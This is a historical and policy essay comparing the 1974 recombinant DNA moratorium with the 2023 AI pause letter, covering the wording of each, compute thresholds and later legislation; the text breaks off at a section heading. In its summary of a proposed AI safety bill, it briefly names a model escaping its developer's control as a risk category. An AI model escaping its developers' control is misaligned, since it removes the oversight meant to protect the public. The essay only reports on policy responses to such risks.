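# The 2023 AI Pause Letter Measured Against the 1974 Recombinant DNA Moratorium

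## The two letters and the events around them

In July 1974, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten other American molecular biologists published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published its own open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Nine days after the date on its letter, the institute itself drew the comparison with the biologists.

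### How biologists spliced genes by 1973

By 1973 biologists could cut a DNA molecule, join it to another, and get a bacterium to copy the result. Cohen, a Stanford geneticist, had devised much of the method and signed the 1974 letter. He explained the steps for general readers in *The Manipulation of Genes*.

Bacteria make enzymes that cut foreign DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. One of them, EcoRI, which came from Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco, cuts the two strands four bases apart, so each piece ends in a short single-stranded tail. All pieces cut by EcoRI have matching tails that stick together, even if the pieces come from different organisms. A second enzyme, ligase, seals the joint.

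The joined DNA needs a way to multiply, since most stretches of DNA cannot copy themselves inside a strange cell. Cohen's group used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. EcoRI cut their plasmid at only one place, and the cut damaged neither the plasmid's ability to copy itself nor its gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline. The group spliced foreign DNA into the gap and mixed the rings with *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, after treating the cells with calcium chloride to make their membranes permeable. Only about one cell in a million took up a plasmid, so the group added tetracycline to kill the rest, and each survivor grew into a colony of identical bacteria. Some plasmids had no foreign DNA in them, so the group still had to examine DNA from the colonies to find the ones that carried the added piece.

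The historian Doogab Yi dates the first success to March 1973. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that by October 1973 the group had put genes from *Xenopus*, a clawed toad, into *E. coli* and seen the bacterium transcribe them into RNA, the first step in using a gene. Earlier ways of joining DNA required a long series of enzymes and some skill in handling them. Cohen called the new procedure "extraordinarily simple", and other laboratories adopted it within months.

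### Why a gut bacterium caused alarm

*E. coli* was the natural choice of host because biologists knew it well, but it also lives in the human intestine. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, told a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, knew that SV40 caused cancer in hamster cells. Bacteria copy their DNA every time they divide, so a strain carrying the viral genes might keep making copies of them if it got into a laboratory worker's gut. *E. coli* also exchanges genetic material with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, a point the signers of the 1974 letter made near the top.

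Pollack pressed Berg to drop the experiment. He and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* calling the dangers of such work "immense". They never sent it because they feared retaliation from the laboratory's director, James Watson, according to Pollack and Cobb (2022) in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* Three years later, Watson himself signed the 1974 letter.

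Nobody knew whether the danger was real. Berg at first saw none, and Mertz called it hypothetical, though she gave up the project. In October 1971 David Jackson, also in Berg's laboratory, joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube. By Yi's account, this was the first time anyone had combined DNA from two wholly unrelated species. That winter Berg decided that his laboratory would not put the combined DNA into living cells. The signers of the 1974 letter wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

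### From the Gordon conference to the NIH guidelines

Berg's decision applied only to his own laboratory. The wider discussion had started in the summer of 1971, when he lectured at a summer school in Erice, Sicily. The history *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* records that about eighty people there stayed up until midnight, drinking beer and arguing about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. In January 1973 Berg organised a meeting on the safety of tumour-virus research at the Asilomar conference centre in California, two years before the famous Asilomar conference at the same place.

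The Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a specialists' meeting in New Hampshire on 11–15 June 1973, turned talk into a formal request. Boyer announced there that the plasmid method worked, and a majority of those present voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The two chairs, Maxine Singer of the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the main American funder of biomedical research) and Dieter Söll of Yale, wrote the letter on their behalf. Singer and Soll (1973) warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and suggested that the Academy set up a study committee. They did not ask for a halt to any work. *Science* printed a version later that year.

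The Academy's president asked Berg for help, and in April 1974 Berg met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By then Cohen had been receiving requests for his plasmid. Before sending it, he made colleagues promise not to use it with tumour viruses, create new combinations of antibiotic resistance, or pass it on. But some of the people who asked for it wanted to do the experiment Berg had given up, according to *Doomsday*, a Time magazine report on the controversy. "I was really shocked," Berg told the magazine. The group decided to ask for a temporary halt to the experiments they thought most dangerous.

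Their letter appeared in *Nature* on 19 July 1974, in *Science* on 26 July, and in the Academy's *Proceedings* the same month. Besides the deferral, the signers asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, which it did that October, and called for an international meeting early the following year. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the meeting took place at Asilomar on 24–27 February 1975. It brought together 86 American biologists and 53 investigators from 16 other countries, along with lawyers, journalists and officials from the agencies that funded the research. After a general halt of seven months, the participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead with containment matched to the risk, but that a few experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being.

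The NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines, which the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* dates to July 1976. The guidelines set levels of physical and biological protection for each class of experiment. Physical protection ranged from ordinary bench practice to airlocks and showers on leaving. The middle level of biological protection required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory.

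### Training runs, and why developers made them larger

The work at issue in 2023 was a computation called a training run. A language model such as GPT-4 is a mathematical function whose output depends on an enormous quantity of adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. In a training run, computers go through a vast body of text, use the model to predict what comes next at each point, measure the error, and shift every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Engineers describe the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses.

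When developers increased the computation, the amount of text and the quantity of adjustable numbers together, the error fell along a fairly smooth curve, and models with lower error also tended to do better at translating, answering examination questions or writing programs. A company could therefore estimate from small runs how far the error would drop in a large one, but not which abilities would come with the drop. Companies paid for larger runs because they could predict the fall in error. The institute worried about the abilities they could not predict, and wrote of "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

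The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that most researchers at the time accepted total computation as a good proxy for a system's power. It also quotes a statement in which OpenAI had reasoned along similar lines before the letter appeared, suggesting that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the computation behind new models grew.

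### Six months in 2023

The institute dated its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations concerned with AI. The other signers first learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign it. No comparable process preceded the 2023 letter, whereas the 1974 letter grew out of a vote at a scientific meeting and ten months of committee work before its authors met to settle their request.

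Somebody shared the AI pause letter on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. Newspapers were reporting on the letter by 29 March. In the same week the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt an ethical framework for AI.

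The institute published its FAQ on 31 March and a policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*, on 12 April. The shortest pause it had asked for was six months, which would have ended on 22 September 2023 if counted from the date on the letter. The institute conceded in the FAQ that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

### The institute's use of 1974

In the FAQ, the institute answered the question of whether anyone had "really done something like this before" by citing the 1975 Asilomar conference. It said that hazards in the 1960s and 1970s had led scientists to halt recombinant DNA experiments. According to the institute, the conference then let scientists and government experts prohibit some experiments and write rules for the rest, which resulted in huge progress in biotechnology.

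Scientists called for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments on safety grounds, and a conference later replaced the halt with rules, but this happened in the 1970s, not the 1960s. There was nothing to halt until Jackson made his hybrid molecule in October 1971. Berg suspended his own work that winter, and the general request came in July 1974. The closest event in the 1960s was in November 1969, when Harvard biologists who had isolated a single gene warned the public about where genetic manipulation might lead. They were concerned about social consequences and did not ask anyone to defer experiments.

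The institute also made the halt sound wider than it was. Berg and his co-signers asked scientists to defer two classes of experiment, and Cohen stressed that most work with the new methods fell outside them. Looser descriptions are common, though, and the National Library of Medicine writes of a moratorium on "rDNA research". "Prohibit" is also too strong. The participants at Asilomar made recommendations, the NIH turned them into conditions for its grants, and none of the legal controls that legislators proposed during the 1970s became law.

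Historians and participants disagree about whether caution led to progress. Berg later suggested that the early caution may have helped the technology succeed. Yi doubts that anyone regulated the technology effectively, and points to the later commercial races, including a breach of the rules during the cloning of the insulin gene in San Francisco.

The 2023 letter does not mention the best-known precedent, the 1974 moratorium. It does mention the "Asilomar AI Principles", but those came from a 2017 meeting on AI that the Future of Life Institute held at the conference centre where the 1975 recombinant DNA meeting took place. A footnote to the letter's statement that society has "hit pause on other technologies" lists human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that descendants inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new powers, such as spreading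 through the air) and eugenics.

At least two of these examples are weaker support than the biologists' halt. Pollack and Cobb report that virologists paused gain-of-function work on bird flu for sixty days after two alarming studies in 2011, and that the United States suspended funding for such experiments in 2014 and lifted the ban in 2017. They find no agreement that there should be a moratorium on germline modification, although the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had already altered embryos that became living children. Eugenics hardly belongs on the list, since nobody suspended it temporarily while experts wrote safety rules.

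In the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* of 31 March, Akhil (2023) commended the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, two 1945 appeals in which atomic scientists tried to restrain the use of the bomb they had helped to build, though neither prevented its use.

Judging whether either call was answered requires asking four questions about each letter. What did the signers ask laboratories to stop? Who signed? Did the signers control the work, meaning that they could stop it themselves rather than only influence people who could? Did laboratories hold back, meaning that the request led them to forgo work they were able and otherwise likely to do? The last question is the hardest to settle because neither an abandoned experiment nor one that nobody planned to run appears in the journals.

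## What each letter asked laboratories to stop

A laboratory can honour a request to stop work only if the people who run it can tell from the text what the request covers. They also need to know when they may go ahead, and outsiders need a way to tell whether they are waiting. The biologists' 1974 letter was fairly clear about which work it covered, but weak on when that work could go ahead and how outsiders could tell whether laboratories were waiting. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter left all three points more open than it needed to.

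### The 1974 request

Berg's group met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. Berg later recalled Norton Zinder saying there that if those present had any guts, they would tell people not to do these experiments. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) repeats the remark. By July the group had made deferring the experiments the first of four recommendations, which the Academy released at a press conference on the 18th.

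*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes deferring certain experiments as the most important of its four recommendations and divides those experiments into two types.

For Type 1 experiments, the signers asked researchers not to build new self-copying plasmids that might bring genes for antibiotic resistance or a bacterial toxin into strains of bacteria that lacked them. They also asked researchers not to build plasmids that combine resistance to several antibiotics in medical use, unless plasmids with that combination already existed in nature. The exception makes sense because another copy in a laboratory probably adds little danger if bacteria outside already pass the combination around.

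The signers asked researchers not to do Type 2 experiments, which join all or part of an animal virus's DNA to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus. The request applied whether or not the animal virus caused tumours. The signers feared that these hybrids might spread more easily among the bacteria in people and other species, and might lead to more cancer or other disease.

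They asked only for care in experiments that put animal DNA into plasmids or into viruses that infect bacteria. They pointed out that the DNA of many animal cells shares sequences with tumour viruses whose genes are made of RNA. These viruses have an enzyme that copies their RNA into DNA, and the copy can become part of the infected cell's chromosomes. A researcher who splices a random piece of animal DNA might therefore pick up viral sequences without knowing it.

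The remaining recommendations were for an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting early in 1975. The committee was to oversee experiments to measure the hazards, develop ways to keep the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines for researchers.

The signers admitted that the risk was only potential, that few experimental data existed, and that the deferral would delay some worthwhile experiments and perhaps end others. They also conceded that nobody could fully predict how the new molecules would behave. But they defined the two types of experiment by their ingredients (a resistance gene, a toxin gene, the DNA of an animal virus), so a researcher could identify them before starting, without such a prediction.

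### Sorting three experiments

In April 1974 Annie Chang and Cohen published an experiment that moved genes from a plasmid of *Staphylococcus*, a bacterium that infects wounds, into *E. coli*. A laboratory planning similar work that August might want to splice a *Staphylococcus* gene for penicillin resistance into a plasmid that already protects bacteria against tetracycline. The new plasmid would copy itself and combine resistance to two drugs that doctors use, so it would belong to Type 1 unless natural plasmids already carried both resistances. The head of the laboratory could settle most of that question in a library before starting the experiment, though the answer might depend on how well anyone had surveyed resistant bacteria.

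Splicing DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into a plasmid is a Type 2 experiment under the 1974 letter. The wording covers "all or segments" of the viral DNA, so using only a fragment still counts. The letter makes no exception for excellent containment or a good medical reason.

Finally, suppose the laboratory wants to put DNA from *Xenopus*, the clawed toad, into a plasmid. *Xenopus* is not a virus, so the plan is not Type 2. The signers described this experiment near the top of their letter as a recent achievement, along with a similar one that used fruit-fly DNA. They asked only that the head of the laboratory weigh such a plan carefully before going ahead. They did not specify how carefully, so she could cancel the experiment or start it the afternoon she read the letter without breaking the request.

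### Where the 1974 wording was loose

Read literally, Type 1 would also cover the toad experiment. Cohen's method identified the right bacteria by their new resistance to tetracycline, so every experiment of this kind creates a new plasmid and puts a resistance gene into a strain that lacked it. The signers cannot have meant to stop all such experiments, because they would then have had no reason to ask for care with animal DNA. By "strains" they presumably meant kinds of bacteria in which the resistance did not occur, as a molecular biologist would have understood in 1974.

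The word "linkage" in Type 2 is too narrow because it covers only the act of joining viral DNA to self-copying DNA. Jackson had already joined SV40 to a plasmid in 1971, and a laboratory that already had such a molecule could have put it into bacteria, the step that alarmed Pollack, without linking anything new.

Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, faced a similar problem with the hybrids he studied of SV40 and adenoviruses, which cause respiratory infections. Researchers had found such hybrids after growing adenoviruses in monkey kidney cells to prepare vaccines. Fredrickson relates that Lewis did not want to share his hybrids unless the recipients acknowledged the possible hazards and took precautions. The hybrids contained DNA from two animal viruses, but nobody had spliced it together in a test tube, and neither type of experiment clearly includes growing a hybrid that already exists.

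It is also unclear whether a DNA copy of an RNA tumour virus counts as DNA "from" the virus. Given what the signers feared, a cautious reader would have assumed it did.

The 1974 letter is vaguer about when the deferral ends than about when it begins, and it describes the end twice, in different words. In the recommendation itself, the deferral lasts until the hazards "have been better evaluated" or until someone develops adequate methods to keep the molecules from spreading. A laboratory confident in its containment might therefore have thought itself free to start. In the closing paragraph, scientists agree not to start until there have been attempts to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions" has followed. Containment alone would not meet that condition, but a partly successful study might. Neither passage names anyone who could declare the condition met.

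The meeting proposed in the 1974 letter gave the deferral a workable way to end. It had an approximate date, a purpose that matched the end condition, and an invitation to the people doing the work, so it was the natural place to decide whether the deferral should continue. The participants replaced the deferral with rules there.

In its closing paragraph, the letter also asks scientists "not to initiate" experiments of either type. A scientist who had begun a Type 2 experiment in June could have claimed that this request did not apply to her, although the recommendation itself is broader and asks scientists to defer such experiments.

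The signers asked for a voluntary deferral and wrote nothing about checking compliance, with no inspector, register or penalty. The way biologists earned credit partly made up for this. As Fredrickson describes the profession, a scientist could claim a discovery only by publishing the evidence and letting others confirm it, so colleagues could usually count on her to make it known. A laboratory that published a Type 2 experiment to get credit for it would have exposed itself. This would not have caught anyone who kept the experiment secret or held back the paper until the deferral ended.

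### The 2023 request

In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for "at least 6 months". It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If a pause could not be put in place quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to jointly write and implement shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The footnote supporting this standard cites a weaker one from the OECD AI Principles, which require that systems not pose unreasonable safety risk.

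AI work in general could continue. The institute encouraged research to make existing systems more accurate, safer and easier to interpret. It also wanted developers to help policymakers strengthen regulation at the same time, and its proposals included new regulatory authorities, liability for harm, watermarks for synthetic content and public funding for safety research.

The 2023 letter's wording is firmer than the 1974 letter's in one respect, because "immediately pause ... the training" plainly covers a run already under way and "not to initiate" does not.

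The final text of the 2023 letter gives no example, number or test for "more powerful than GPT-4". An early draft gave GPT-5 as an example, which the institute removed as an error. The head of an AI laboratory must also decide whether the pause applies before training a model, while the model's power becomes clear afterwards, a problem the biologist did not have.

Developers could predict part of it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company trained a series of small models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their errors:

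L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the model's error when it predicts the next word, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models. The exponent b is negative, so the error falls as compute rises, while c is the error that remains however much compute is used. Shortly after the large run began, the company used the curve to predict GPT-4's final error very accurately. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks. Most of those forecasts were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

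But OpenAI wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, performance had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. So in 2023 a laboratory could forecast a new model's error rate quite well and its score on some tests fairly well, but those forecasts did not establish whether the model would be "more powerful than GPT-4" in the sense that worried the institute.

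### The institute's suggestion of a compute threshold

Readers noticed the gap within days, and the Future of Life Institute's FAQ of 31 March included their objection that "we don't even know what 'more powerful than GPT-4' means". The institute replied that training compute was a good proxy for power and that a pause "could, for example," apply to runs above "some threshold", but it gave no figure. Elsewhere in the FAQ it described the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". This was a third criterion, since a model's size (its number of adjustable parameters) and its training compute can vary separately. The FAQ was the clearest account of the request, but it opens with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the signers' views.

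If the Future of Life Institute had written "more training compute than GPT-4" into the letter, OpenAI could have applied the limit, but its competitors would have had to guess the number. OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute or training method, citing both competition and safety. Even the graphs in the technical report give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. In the newsletter that carried its call for a pause, the institute remarked that OpenAI had departed from the norm by giving no details about the model.

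Outsiders have since made good estimates of GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, puts it at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty million billion billion operations, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* Epoch estimates such figures because developers often do not report them, and its guide to the method, *Estimation*, warns that the work can be challenging.

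### One training run under two readings

Suppose that in May 2023 a company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It has cleaner data than OpenAI had for GPT-4, and its engineers expect the model to score 88% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and 79 on DROP, a test of reading comprehension and arithmetic. The company's numbers are invented. The GPT-4 scores come from OpenAI's technical report.

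| How to read "more powerful" | Imagined run | GPT-4 | Inside the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, on Epoch AI's estimate | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
| Training compute, if that estimate is twice too high | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| Score on MMLU | 88% | 86.4% | Yes |
| Score on DROP | 79 | 80.9 | No |

If the letter's limit is measured by training compute, the company may start, because its run uses only about 60% of GPT-4's estimated compute. If the limit is measured by MMLU score, the company should wait. A bigger run on poor data could exceed the compute limit and still score below GPT-4. The answer based on compute would also change if GPT-4's true compute were half the estimate, which nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out that May.

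The benchmark reading also depends on which test one picks. By some tests, systems "more powerful than GPT-4" existed before GPT-4 did. An earlier system adapted specially to DROP had outscored GPT-4 on it, with 88.4. In OpenAI's table of exam results, GPT-3.5, the older and weaker model, scored 36 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American school mathematics contest, and GPT-4 scored 30. Averaging many tests would require someone to choose the tests and the weights, which the institute had not done.

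Measuring power by benchmarks also conflicts with the institute's request that laboratories make existing systems more accurate. A more accurate GPT-4 would get more questions right and so count as more powerful than GPT-4, which means the institute would have recommended and forbidden the same work. The conflict may have been smaller in practice, since OpenAI found that fine-tuning GPT-4 on human feedback barely changed its exam results, which came mostly from the original training on text.

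The compute reading is better, mainly because a laboratory can apply it before starting work. Like the biologists' types, it sorts work by its inputs. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that OpenAI's newer flagship model needed less compute than its predecessor, so a pause on runs larger than GPT-4.5's would not have covered GPT-5. Epoch's figures also cover only the final training run. With earlier experiments included, GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5, so the ranking depends on what one counts. For some models, the two readings are not independent. Epoch AI inferred its low-precision figure of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, from the model's benchmark scores.

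### How long, who, and how to check

The AI letter called for a pause of "at least 6 months" but did not make clear what would end it. The pause might end after six months, or once the shared protocols were in effect. It might also last longer, since the Future of Life Institute wanted developers to hold off on powerful systems until "we are confident" of good effects and manageable risks, without saying who "we" were. If the protocols had been only half finished when the six months ended on 22 September 2023, a laboratory could have cited the date to justify resuming training, and a critic could have cited the unfinished protocols to object. The biologists set no end date either, but they had called a meeting that could settle when to resume.

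The Future of Life Institute did not name the "key actors", although it said in its FAQ that only a "very small pool" of developers could train such systems. A company in that pool would have recognised itself, but would not have known whether it was still supposed to stop if a rival refused. The institute argued that the laboratories probably wanted a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. That makes sense as a plan for joint action, but it does not tell a laboratory what to do if the others do not join. The biologists asked colleagues to "join with the members of this committee", who had taken on the deferral themselves, and did not make it conditional on everybody else joining.

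Unlike the biologists, the institute asked for verification. But its letter did not suggest how anyone could verify a halt, as *Wired* noted in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. The closest it came was a call for "oversight and tracking" of large pools of computing power, which it listed among the measures for policymakers to develop during the pause. The means of checking the pause would therefore have arrived after it had begun. Publication was also a weaker safeguard than it had been for the biologists, because a company could train a model in private for months and release it later without saying when it had done the work or how much compute it had used.

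The institute did not define "quickly" or say which governments should impose the moratorium. *Wired* wrote that government action within six months was unlikely.

### How lawmakers have defined the threshold since

Lawmakers soon had to solve the same problem of definition. They chose round compute figures that a developer could compare with its own records, rather than trying to find out GPT-4's compute and basing a threshold on it.

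President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report large training runs to the federal government, but not to stop them. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, about five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Developers also had to report planned runs above the threshold and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. That lower threshold resembles the approach of 1974 because it depends on what goes into the experiment as well as its size.

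President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to Epoch AI, the first model above the order's general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released the following month. But the reporting duty could already have applied to training runs in progress while the order was in force.

The European Union set a lower threshold and allows exceptions to it. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative compute matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company behind the imagined run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will cross the threshold. The company may argue that the model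 is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

That arrangement resolves most of the disagreement in the table above. The same run that might have escaped the 2023 letter would fall under the European rules unless its developer could show that the model was weak. The requirements are also much milder than a pause. The developer may continue training but has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

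*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defends this limited use of compute. It describes training compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", further from risk than capabilities are, though relatively easy to measure. On that account, compute should not be a direct basis for high-stakes decisions, and the American order and the European Act were right to use it mainly for other purposes. A request to stop training is a high-stakes decision, so by this reasoning a compute threshold alone would have been a poor basis for the 2023 pause, even though it is the most workable reading of the letter.

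Fixed compute thresholds can also become outdated. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses the researcher Sara Hooker's objection that compute may not track risk and that thresholds may soon become obsolete. It replies that Hooker lacks nuance about what such thresholds can and should do. On obsolescence, at least, later figures support her view. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 a single site could complete that many in a month. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A pause threshold fixed at GPT-4 would by now cover a great deal of ordinary commercial work. The European Commission must adjust the EU's threshold when technology requires it.

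The European rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the obligations for general-purpose models stayed in place.

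The United States has no federal compute threshold for developers in force. California adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in a September 2025 law that reserves the heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In Congress, members of both parties support mandatory safety frameworks for the most advanced models, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster.

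Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises one of the competing proposals, a framework from Anthropic. It would cover only developers that build very large models and have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Under the draft bill based on it, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The judge could block the model's release or use, whereas in 2023 the institute asked governments to stop the training itself.

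## The eleven signers of 1974 and the experiments they controlled

The signers of the 1974 letter promised to defer the experiments themselves and asked others to do the same. Such a promise matters most when the person making it can keep it without anyone else's agreement. Whether each of the eleven could do so depended on what work he directed in mid-1974 and whether the request covered it. The head of a laboratory decided which experiments his students and assistants did, so he could stop a Type 1 or Type 2 experiment there by refusing to allow it. A signer who directed no such work could only persuade others. Berg had used this power almost three years before he signed the letter.

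### The experiment Berg gave up in 1971

After Mertz described the plan to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, Pollack telephoned Berg to object. In his oral history, *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry*, Berg (2000) recalls that he first thought the call outrageous, then ran out of answers to Pollack's objections. He consulted Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist who had been speaking about the military uses of the new genetics. Lederberg would not tell him to go ahead. He said that harm was possible and that Berg had to take responsibility for it.

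*Science, Interrupted* (2025), from the Science History Institute's podcast Distillations, dates Berg's decision to stop to December 1971. In a 1977 documentary, Berg explained that he would have taken the risk if he alone had been exposed to it, but he doubted that he had the right to take it for the people who worked with and around him.

Berg and his student Mertz remember the plan differently. Berg insists that he wanted to carry genes into mammalian cells and never meant to put the hybrid into bacteria. In the Distillations account, Mertz had reversed the experiment so that bacteria would copy the viral genes. If so, the project that alarmed Pollack was largely hers, and she lost it. She thought it was a good project, but says she was "just a lowly grad student" and the decision was not hers to make, as was usual in laboratories of the time.

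The episode is a less clear example of restraint. Jackson, who had made the hybrid molecule, had already accepted a job in Michigan, and Berg had to call his new chief to delay Jackson's move until he finished. Berg suspects he would not have shelved the experiment if Jackson had stayed. The hybrid would not have multiplied in *E. coli* anyway, because Jackson had inserted the viral DNA into a stretch the plasmid needed to copy itself, but nobody in the laboratory knew that at the time. Berg did give something up, though, by also putting off the transfer into mammalian cells, which he considered easy and which was the purpose of the project.

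In 1971 Berg's decision to hold back was nearly enough to stop the experiments, because the method needed six enzymes and Mertz doubted that any other laboratory had all six. Then she and Ronald Davis, another Stanford biochemist, found that EcoRI leaves sticky ends, which reduced the number of enzymes needed to two. In her words, splicing became something that "a bright high school student might be able to do". By 1974 other laboratories could do the experiments even if Berg did not, so a request to stop needed more signers.

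### What the eleven worked on

The signers cited three sets of experiments as the reason for their concern, all from laboratories run by signers. These were published papers by Cohen and Boyer on plasmids with resistance genes, a paper in press on the toad DNA, and unpublished results from Hogness, Davis and Boyer on fruit-fly DNA. Few people outside those laboratories could have known the unpublished results in any detail.

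The table applies the test to all eleven signers. It draws mainly on Berg's recollections and those of Cohen (2009), in *Science, Biotechnology, and Recombinant DNA*.

| Signer | Institution | Work in mid-1974 | Did the request cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Berg | Stanford | SV40, and ways of joining its DNA to other DNA | Yes, Type 2. He had stopped the experiment in 1971 |
| Stanley Cohen | Stanford | Plasmids that carry antibiotic resistance, and gene splicing with them | In part. New combinations of resistance were Type 1 |
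| Herbert Boyer | University of California, San Francisco | EcoRI, and gene splicing with Cohen | In part, as for Cohen |
| Ronald Davis | Stanford | Adapting lambda, a virus of bacteria, to carry spliced genes | Only if he added animal-virus DNA |
| David Hogness | Stanford | Fruit-fly genes in plasmids | No. The signers asked only for care |
| David Baltimore | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Tumour viruses, especially those with RNA genes | Only if he joined DNA copies of them to self-copying DNA, and even then the wording was unclear |
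| Daniel Nathans | Johns Hopkins | SV40 DNA, which he cut into fragments and mapped | Only if he joined it to self-copying DNA |
| Sherman Weissman | Yale | The sequence of SV40 DNA | Only if he joined it to self-copying DNA |
| James Watson | Cold Spring Harbor | Director of a laboratory where others studied tumour viruses | Only if someone there spliced viral DNA |
| Norton Zinder | Rockefeller | Viruses that infect bacteria | No |
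| Richard Roblin | Harvard | No known gene splicing. He had written on gene therapy | No |

Berg, Cohen and Boyer had full control, since they knew how to do the experiments and their own research led towards them. Davis, Baltimore, Nathans and Weissman each had either the viral DNA for a Type 2 experiment or something to carry it, and could have asked a colleague for the other. Watson could decide for a whole institution. Berg remembers that after the 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, Watson banned cats and feline leukaemia viruses from Cold Spring Harbor because he worried that the viruses might cause cancer in people.

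The last column suggests that the signers, to some extent, spared themselves. Hogness and Davis did not have to interrupt their work, and the toad and fruit-fly experiments, which the signers listed among their reasons for concern, could continue with care. Even Cohen gave up little. For his experiments with *Staphylococcus* he had chosen a gene for penicillin resistance because *E. coli* already had such resistance and the transfer would add nothing new. In effect, the letter was a request that everyone else accept limits that Berg and Cohen already observed. The two of them therefore gave up little by making the promise, but this also made it easy to believe.

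### How seven names became eleven

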